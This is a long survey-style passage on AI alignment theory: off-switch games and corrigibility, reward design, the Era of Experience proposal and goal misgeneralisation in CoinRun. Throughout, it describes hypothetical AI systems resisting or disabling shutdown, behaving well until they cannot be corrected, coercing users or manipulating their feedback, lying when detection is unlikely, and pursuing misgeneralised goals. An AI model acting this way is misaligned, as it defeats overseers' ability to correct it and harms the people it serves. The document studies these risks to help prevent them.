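With a rational human, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure of +1 gains slightly by deferring, which is worth 0.99, compared with 0.97 for acting. Deferring helps because the human's choice carries information about whether the action is good. If the robot believed the switch was pressed at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

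### Human error

The robot has less incentive to defer if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whatever the stakes. In the first example, deferring is worth 0.6 − 1.4$e$, so the robot still defers unless she is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time. If the robot is instead 90 per cent sure of +1, acting is worth 0.7 and deferring is worth 0.9 − 1.1$e$, so it will act without consulting her once $e$ exceeds about 18 per cent.

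Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that robots sometimes shouldn't let a person switch them off. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. Designers could make a robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty about its reward, but this makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

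*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down properly. Among them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Neither is safe to assume when a tired operator is watching the system on a screen. A very capable robot might also treat most adults as the car treats the toddler, and it would be right to overrule them only if its beliefs about their goals were correct.

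### Missing hypotheses

If the robot now believes the action is worth +1 or +2, with no chance of −2, it will consider the action good whatever the human does. If she reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game based on an error of this kind. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and advises the robot. But the robot's reward function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, so one game in 20 ends in a loss of 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, which the other games can't make up because none yields more than 2.

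An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If engineers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid situations where it can be shut down, if it is able to. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes working robots shut down too. A reward that matches what the robot expects to lose makes the outcome depend on trivial drawbacks and advantages, such as whether the switch contains useful parts.

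Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell proved in 2017 that a robot does no harm on average by departing from human orders, provided its beliefs about the human's reward are correct. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw. Milli and her co-authors also proposed a safeguard, in which the robot follows orders at first and keeps following them if its model predicts them badly. Carey replies that this fails if the robot treats a better and a worse action as the same, because it will then predict every order perfectly but always carry out the worse action.

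Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks a CIRL agent could include one. His argument is convincing because an off switch is mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem about deferring assumes they haven't made this particular mistake.

### Uncertainty that runs out

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that even a robot with reason to defer now may do better to resist shutdown, learn what people want and then act on it. In the first example, deferring is worth 0.46 if the human errs 10 per cent of the time. If the robot could instead disable its switch and find out the action's true value, losing 0.05 in the process, doing so would be worth 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their model excludes this option by making the human's decision the robot's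 only source of information.

This does no harm if the robot discovers the truth, because it then does what the human wanted. It is dangerous if the robot learns everything it can and is still wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, imagines an agent that is certain people want paperclips and unsure only of the colour. The agent has a reason to listen until somebody reveals the colour, and none afterwards.

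Russell replies that an agent could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would stay cautious and ask permission. Gathering information is also an action people may want to stop, so the agent has a reason to ask first unless the gathering is sure to be harmless. Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, whether or not it has become certain. From then on it maximises the average of its remaining hypotheses, which he expects to be far from human values under any rule people currently know how to write. He adds that an agent that can foresee when it will stop exploring will protect itself in advance.

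Russell also argues that a slightly wrong goal may be good enough. If maximising it still gave people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the agent. But a goal can look almost right and still lose much more than 0.1 per cent of that value when an agent maximises it, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed for rewards that omit something people care about. Both replies depend on how good the prior and the update rule are, so the objection about exhausted uncertainty is largely the same as Carey's.

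*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Aran Nayebi, gives a related no-go result for agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In its setting, shutdown gives zero reward forever, while the proxy reward stays positive even in states that people consider catastrophic, so such an agent has no reason to choose shutdown. Instead of relying on uncertainty, Nayebi proposes ranking deference, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and limiting side effects strictly above the task reward. He proves that this works in a version of the off-switch game. The designers would still have to define each of these values and get a trained system to adopt them in that order.

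### What the designers still have to specify

Making an agent uncertain about its reward mostly shifts the original difficulty to another part of the design. Designers no longer need to write down what people want, but they do need to choose a prior over possible rewards and a rule for learning from people's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that designers can't get that rule from observation alone.

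Russell considers this real progress. He compares it to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number and writing down an algorithm that provably finds it. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but says that nobody knows such a rule. The comparison also makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, and there is no comparable check on an inferred goal. Still, an agent that treats its reward as incomplete can ask its designers about some of what they left out, which an agent with a fixed reward has no reason to do.

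The off-switch theorem, like the repairs to AIXI, assumes that designers can choose what the agent's planner evaluates. The 2022 blog post also says that training by gradient descent offers no natural way to include uncertainty about reward. Russell replied that future systems may combine neural networks with more programmable methods, as game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already do by adding a search over possible moves.

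### Assistants that use trained networks

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of this mixed kind. It helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a single network. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict rewards and the player's next actions, and uses a search procedure to plan with those predictions.

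With a simulated player and houses that the assistant had never seen, the results were as follows.

| | Share of house finished | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| With basic PPO assistant | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, the assistant removed the others at that height. These results are strong evidence that assistants built on neural networks can defer usefully to people in a complicated task. But the simulator had access to the correct house in every training episode and could reward each block accordingly. Laidlaw and colleagues want to extend the method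 to language models, which would require simulated users whose goals resemble those of real users.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without further training. Its procedure, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each question would improve the result. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

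On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, it often answered first and waited for the correction. A language model played the users in these tests, and none of these simulated users wanted to shut the assistant down.

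REVOIR keeps its uncertainty in a list outside the network, where people can inspect it. The list contains only what the language model proposes, so Carey's objection still applies if it omits what the user wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they act. These models generally asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort, so extra reasoning doesn't by itself make a model check what its user wants.

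## The Era of Experience proposal and the design of a sufficient reward

Designers assume that some reward function expresses what they want, whether they write it themselves or have an agent infer it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a general version of this assumption, the *reward hypothesis*. It states that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Sutton describes reward as a way to state goals in terms of experience.

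### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where each gamble assigns probabilities to possible histories of observations and actions. They ask when a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, can reproduce these preferences. They prove that it can if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

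- **Completeness.** The designer can compare any two gambles, even if she is indifferent between them. She can't regard them as incomparable, as some people regard justice and mercy.
- **Transitivity.** Her preferences don't go round in a circle. If she prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, she prefers an apple to chocolate.
- **Independence.** If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
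- **Continuity.** If she ranks the banana between the other two, some weighting of the coin makes a toss between an apple and chocolate exactly as good as a banana.
- **Temporal indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories may weaken her preference between them, but never reverses it. The amount of weakening depends only on the step.

The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility $u$ for every history, and the reward for a step could simply be the change in utility it brings. But computing that reward might require remembering everything that has happened so far. Temporal indifference removes the need for memory. The utility of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

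$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the discounted return from earlier, except that the discount $\gamma$ can vary from step to step.

Reasonable goals can break these axioms. Suppose the owner of an office wants as many rooms cleaned as possible, with an average of no more than one scuffed wall a day. One robot cleans 10 rooms a day and scuffs one wall, while another cleans 20 and scuffs two. The owner prefers the first robot, because the second exceeds the limit. If whichever robot she buys will work only on days when a coin lands heads, the first would average 5 rooms and half a scuff a day, and the second 10 rooms and one scuff. Both stay within the limit, so she now prefers the second. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that goals with such limits don't always fit the hypothesis.

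### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example. An agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, and its state is only its position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward can make these four policies better than all the others.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the reason, which is easiest to see if the agent may start on any square. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up must be equally good moves on every square. So a policy that goes left on some squares and up on others is also optimal, even though it fails the task.

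Such tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express some of these sets but not all.

The fix can be easy, however. If the state also included the agent's last move, a reward of 1 for repeating it would be enough. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and several co-authors resolved a closely related example in 2022 by enlarging the state. The tasks that no reward can express are therefore a weak objection to using reward, if designers can record what matters about the past in the state.

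### From an expressible goal to a usable reward

Finding a suitable reward is much harder than proving that one exists. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for any task or reports that none exists. But designers must supply a complete description of the environment and a precise statement of the task, such as a list of all the acceptable policies. A ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves has about $10^{60}$ policies. As with the existence proof by Leike and colleagues, anyone who could supply these inputs for a real office would already have done most of the work of designing the reward.

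Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that starts from preferences satisfying the axioms, but psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the first four. Bowling and colleagues reply that people can have rational goals without pursuing them rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but designers using the algorithm still have to infer those goals from people's inconsistent choices.

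A reward may also work in one environment and fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by some reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A designer therefore needs to know exactly which environment the agent will work in, which is seldom possible for an agent that will run for years in a changing world.

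*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* reports that experts usually search by hand for a reward that both improves performance and speeds up learning. This search can go badly wrong, as the faults Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards show.

### The kitchen robot

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and that different rewards in different environments could produce abilities as distinct as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. This is a claim about ability rather than good behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to recall where they are, language to predict mess from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less of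 it.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Its designers would have to add constraints to prevent this, and recheck them whenever the family got a new pet or had a baby. Glukhov considers it absurd to hope that the robot could learn these constraints by trial and error.

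Glukhov's example shows that a reward can be sufficient to make an agent capable but not to make it safe. This is compatible with the hypothesis that reward can produce perception, planning and social intelligence, because a robot that disposes of a family needs those abilities too.

### Rewards from measured consequences

Four years later, David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, returned to the subject with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that agents will soon learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years. They accept that a single reward signal doesn't seem enough to steer a general-purpose AI towards whatever its users want, and they sketch a way to choose the rewards.

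Silver and Sutton begin by criticising rewards based on human judgement. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the reward reflects what the expert expects to happen. The assistant then can't discover good advice that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what an action causes. A language tutor could be rewarded for the student's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could be rewarded for tensile strength in a simulator. Human opinions can also be grounded if they report a consequence. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which Silver and Sutton consider better evidence than an expert's view of the recipe.

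The world offers a great many such signals, so something has to choose among them. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. Users also say how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton call the arrangement *bi-level optimisation*. They give no equations, but it could be written as

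$$\pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_w(g_t)\Big], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w F(\pi_w)$$

Here $g_t$ stands for the measured signals at step $t$, $r_w$ for the reward network with weights $w$, and $F$ for the user's satisfaction. At the lower level, the agent finds the policy that maximizes reward under the current network. The upper level adjusts the network's weights to increase the user's satisfaction with that policy.

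Suppose the network starts by adding the user's daily steps, in thousands, to her hours of sleep. A strenuous plan gives her 12,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, for a reward of 17. A gentler one gives her 8,000 steps and 8 hours, for a reward of 16, so the agent recommends the strenuous plan. She complains of exhaustion, and the network doubles the weight on sleep without her having to say how much an hour of it is worth. The reward is now 22 for the strenuous plan and 24 for the gentler one, so the agent recommends the gentler one.

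Silver and Sutton say that this process could often correct a misaligned reward step by step. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, they say, signs of human concern would change the reward before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people adjust the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming the system, and add that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

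Silver and Sutton also acknowledge new dangers. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. On the other hand, they think real-world delays may slow AI self-improvement, since trials of a new drug, for example, take time however clever the agent is.

### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies agents of this kind, agrees that they are a likely route to very capable AI. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the plan for steering them would fail. He first criticises the grounded rewards. An agent that maximised some function of heart rate, sleep and steps could force its user to exercise under threat of death, or drug her to make her sleep. If a wearable tracker counted the steps, the agent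 could attach it to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to improve a user's Spanish results could accumulate money and copies of itself in case they proved useful, or bribe the examiner.

Byrnes thinks human feedback doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can also force or manipulate people into giving good feedback. Silver suggested in a DeepMind podcast that a system could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness, and Byrnes makes the same point about that idea. Silver also said in the podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

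For the upper level, Byrnes imagines a network that can combine 100 signals in any proportion, though he admits he may have misread a vague description. He calls these combinations "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help if they all make a powerful agent dangerous.

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today. Developers who see an agent misbehave can switch it off, change the reward and try again, as the designers of the racing boat could have done. This stops working once an agent can plan to avoid correction. If the agent wants something its developers would correct, it may behave well until nobody can switch it off. Byrnes therefore expects the approach to produce impressive and profitable systems until it suddenly becomes very dangerous.

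The agent also may not end up wanting the reward itself. Byrnes notes that such agents choose plans using a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward function in new situations. This mismatch could in theory cancel out a flaw in the reward function and leave the agent well behaved, but he sees no reason to expect that. He doesn't extend the argument to today's language models. He treats their kindness as some evidence of their real tendencies because they learned it from human text. Agents that learn mainly from their own reward wouldn't inherit that kindness.

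Byrnes's examples make the danger plausible, but they don't prove that every combination of signals is dangerous. Much depends on how the two levels interact, and each of the obvious versions has a problem. In the fitness example, an agent that judges everything by the original weights expects a reward of 17 a day if the user stays quiet and 16 if she complains and gets the gentler plan, so it has a reason to keep her from complaining. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that designers could instead treat human feedback as the agent's overall objective. The agent would then have reason to accept a change of weights, but also to pressure the user into reporting that she was satisfied. Armstrong and colleagues found much the same motive in their analysis of riggable learning. Neither problem matters if the agent is too limited to influence the user, so the proposal could work well for a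 long time, as Byrnes expects.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems. Byrnes replied that developers could fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model by ordinary trial and error, but that he was worried about later systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. Byrnes also criticises a talk in which Sutton asked whether the threat people see in AIs that don't exist yet is a property of the AIs or a projection. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton make detailed predictions about such AIs in their chapter by reasoning about the algorithms, and says that people can reason about the AIs' motives in the same way.

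### Reward function design

Byrnes thinks that a suitable reward probably exists but that nobody knows what it is. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls for researchers to work out which rewards, if any, would produce a capable agent that cares about people for their own sake. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change what the agent learns to do. If developers swap the rewards for winning and losing in the board game Othello, the same algorithm becomes very good at losing.

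He illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. The penalty applies only when the grader detects a lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught. If an undetected lie adds 1 to the reward and a detected one subtracts 9, lying increases the reward on average whenever the chance of detection is below 10 per cent. Training can therefore teach the agent to judge when it is safe to lie.

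In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards "behaviourist" if they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward in the technical literature is behaviourist, and he argues that all such rewards will eventually lead a powerful agent to scheme. He contrasts such an agent with a person who would refuse to destroy a distant planet in exchange for a cup of bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody could ever find out.

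Byrnes's explanation is that people can receive reward just by thinking. Believing that a friend is suffering feels bad even when she is far away, which he calls sympathy reward. People also feel good when they imagine people they admire approving of them. He calls this approval reward and thinks it may happen thousands of times a day. An AI agent with similar rewards would need a reward function that responds to what it is thinking as well as what it does. Byrnes believes that human brains do something like this, using a rudimentary form of the techniques researchers use to interpret neural networks.

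Another option is to stop updating an agent's desires before they fit the flaws in its reward too closely. Byrnes thinks that ending the updates after a set time would be too crude. He also thinks that more selective limits have their own problems, since the result may depend on what the agent happens to learn first.

### What is known about reward in the brain

The argument from human instincts assumes that people learn by reinforcement in the relevant sense. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute this, partly because they define reinforcement learning differently. The best-known evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, cites a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, which linked dopamine activity to the error

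$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

As in Q-learning, the error measures how far experience differs from what was expected. The first time a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1, the error is 1 and the value of the sound rises. Once the sound fully predicts the cheese, the cheese produces no error. Dopamine activity therefore appears to carry a correction to expectations, but knowing this doesn't reveal what the brain counts as rewarding.

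Some philosophers and scientists identify reward with innate signals from things such as food and injury, and others with achieving goals that people acquire, such as their children's well-being. De Font-Reaulx argues that the innate signals are only evidence about a deeper quantity that the mind tries to maximise. On this account, a person who presses a button to stimulate her reward signal creates misleading evidence, much like an optical illusion, and has no reason to press it if she knows this. The account resembles Everitt and Hutter's treatment of reward as evidence of a true utility function. It would also fail if the signal were consistently misleading, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food.

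The brain also seems to use more than one signal. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes considers a bird learning to sing. Better singing should earn more reward, but a bird that sings badly needs more reason to practise. Citing work by the neuroscientists Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg, he reports that the part of the brain that controls the song and the part that decides whether to practise receive different signals.

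Separate training signals may matter even more for sympathy. Byrnes imagines a camper who wakes to see a huge spider running towards him. If the bad signal retrained his whole brain, he might avoid camping, but he might also become less likely to recognise spiders. Brains seem to prevent this by training perception mainly on prediction. An AI that received reward for believing that people are happy would need similar protection, or training might make it believe this whether or not it was true.

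### How reliably human instincts produce decency

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people have innate drives towards empathy, following norms and ordinary social relationships. If he is right, the human reward function is fairly reliable, but these drives don't ensure that people treat each other well. Someone who enjoys his friends' approval may enjoy mocking a stranger for wearing the wrong jeans. Byrnes cites European settlers who killed or enslaved Native Americans when it suited them, and most of them presumably had normal social instincts. People also grow up among others who teach them and can punish them, so the reward function is only partly responsible for how they turn out.

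Human history therefore shows that learning from reward can produce capable agents who care about others, but not that such agents can safely hold far more power than everyone else. Developers would also copy one trained system many times, so a flaw in its reward could affect every copy. By contrast, if 5 per cent of people lack normal social drives, the other 95 per cent can restrain them.

People also act against their own reward signals. Byrnes gives the example of someone who avoids a drug because he doesn't want to become addicted, or takes medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant. Most people would admire this, but a designer might be alarmed if an AI modified its own reward function for similar reasons.

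Finding out how the instincts work may take a long time. A commenter on Byrnes's critique notes that evolution had a long time to tinker with human motivation. Byrnes spent years on the neuroscience and has some hypotheses, but in December 2025 he said they needed much more work, especially data on how the relevant parts of the brain connect. He had no reward function to propose for an AI.

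## The CoinRun agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

Even if a reward function matches the intended goal exactly, training on it may produce an agent that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any, so the reward matches what the designers want.

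The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels and always put the coin against the wall at the far right. After training, they moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was the same across ten training runs with different random seeds.

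An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, which hides much of the failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a crude program that only moved right and sometimes jumped at random managed 55.50 per cent. They think the difference may come from the agent's skill at staying alive. In one level the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in plain view behind it. The coin may have slightly influenced Langosco and colleagues' agents, which missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

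Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. They built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. PPO, the training algorithm, also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. So the policy and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin, moving right and touching the wall, although both had trained on the same correct reward.

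### Useless keys and a misleading guide

In another of their environments, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests, but only opening a chest gives a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying.

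Researchers set up both of those failures on purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found another in an agent that other researchers had built to learn by watching others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner often showed it the right order. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite the penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent's inputs included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

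The agent failed in a less harmful way when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They call this a failure of capability, because the agent no longer acted competently. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills and can use them to reach much worse outcomes. Ngo and colleagues add that making an agent better at predicting the effects of its actions could increase goal misgeneralisation, because it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

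Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for telling the two failures apart. It estimates the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some reward rather than a device following fixed rules without any goal. On a small grid, that probability was more than 99.9 per cent for a path that led straight to the goal's old position and about 7 per cent for a mostly random path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Neither this test nor Shah and colleagues' definition requires the network to represent its goal internally.

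### Two policies with the same score

This example compares two hypothetical CoinRun policies that never die. One goes to the coin, and the other runs right. Getting the coin earns a reward of 1, and we assume the policy that runs right misses the coin whenever it has been moved.

| Training levels with the coin moved | Average reward, coin-seeker | Average reward, right-runner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
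| 2 in 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If the coin is always at the end of the level, the two policies earn the same reward, and no amount of further training on such levels would reveal which one the designers wanted. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the version that concerns agents *goal-environment ambiguity* and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may lead to goal misgeneralisation. It also cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent can be robustly capable only if it has learned how its environment works. Training doesn't put the same pressure on an agent to learn the intended goal. An agent that is wrong about lava dies and loses reward, but one with the wrong goal loses nothing as long as the coin stays at the end.

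Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward fitted either goal, colour or shape, so an observer can't tell whether this was a mistake without asking the designers which one they cared about.

When 2 levels in 100 have a moved coin, the reward favours the coin-seeker by only 0.02. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin this often was enough to greatly reduce goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, and that moving it more often helped further. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), agents in two simple maze games kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In a third game, about 1 per cent was enough.

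Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a general version of the example. Training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume it may stop at any policy whose reward is within some margin of the maximum, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than this margin, at least one policy within the margin pursues the wrong goal perfectly. The right-runner in the table falls within a margin of 0.02. The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy, but not how likely this is.

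Their remedy is to train the agent on the levels where its regret, or lost reward, is highest. The right-runner's regret is only 0.02 on average, but it is 1 on every level with a moved coin. A program that selects levels with high regret would therefore keep choosing those levels until the agent went for the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way to within a small margin of the ideal will do almost as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, their best version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it was given the highest possible score for each level. When it had to estimate this score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels, and some way of producing those levels.

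### Which goal training picks

If two policies earn the same reward, the reward alone doesn't determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are simpler for the network to learn, or that the agent achieves more often along the way. "Move right" is a simpler rule than "find the coin", and an agent collects keys before it opens chests.

What an agent learns also depends on its starting point. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a network that behaves like a mixture of fixed policies, where training changes only how often it uses each one. They prove that training eliminates the policies that earn less than the maximum reward. Among those that earn the maximum, if the network used one more often than another at the start, training increases that advantage.

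Suppose an untrained agent runs right in 30 per cent of episodes, seeks the coin in 10 per cent and wanders without reward in the other 60 per cent. The coin is always at the end, so running right and seeking the coin both earn 1. Under Barzdukas and colleagues' equations, by the time wandering has fallen to 1 per cent of episodes, running right has risen to 95 per cent and seeking the coin has fallen to 4 per cent. Running right increased because the agent tried it more often than seeking the coin, so training reinforced it more often. A real network doesn't consist of fixed policies, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

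### Optimised for reward and optimising for it

The essay *Utility ≠ Reward*, based on a 2019 talk, introduces ideas from a longer report that Evan Hubinger and his co-authors published that year. It distinguishes between what a process optimises a system for and what the system itself is optimising for, if anything. Engineers optimise a bottle cap for sealing bottles, but the cap has no aims. Evolution optimised people for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things, such as families, good food and a legacy. If they wanted to pass on their genes as such, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular.

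Training likewise optimised the CoinRun agent for collecting coins without making it try to collect them. As with REINFORCE, a policy normally has no access to the reward when it acts. The agent that followed the misleading guide shows that access wouldn't necessarily help, though an agent that can predict its score might also learn to pursue it. Hubinger and his co-authors were especially concerned about *mesa-optimisers*, trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and an agent that runs through a wall may be more like the bottle cap than a mesa-optimiser.

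Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about training from evolution. Critics such as Quintin Pope object that evolution selects genes, which only set up a brain that then learns for decades from experience that evolution has no access to. Training adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour directly, so it may control what the agent learns much more tightly. Critics also point out that someone who loves ice cream grew up in a world with ice cream, whereas the CoinRun agent had finished training before its coin was moved. On this view, the better comparison is with learning during a single lifetime, the kind Byrnes studies.

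These objections weaken the comparison as a guide to how often training will go wrong. They matter less to the claim that an optimising process can produce a capable agent with a different goal, because CoinRun shows this without relying on biology.

### High reward in training

Designers can't guarantee even that a trained agent will maximise reward, although the first half of the argument against fixed rewards is sometimes stated as if they could. The CoinRun agent left coins uncollected in the test levels even though the reward function hadn't changed. Its designers had observed high reward only on the *training distribution*, the range of situations from which training draws its examples. *Utility ≠ Reward* says that at best designers know a system is optimal on that distribution. With a large network they usually can't prove even that, because the convergence theorems cover much simpler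 learners.

Even a perfect reward function wouldn't guarantee that an agent pursues the goal its designers intended. The designers would also have to show either that training covered every situation that matters or that the agent learned the right goal from the situations it did cover.

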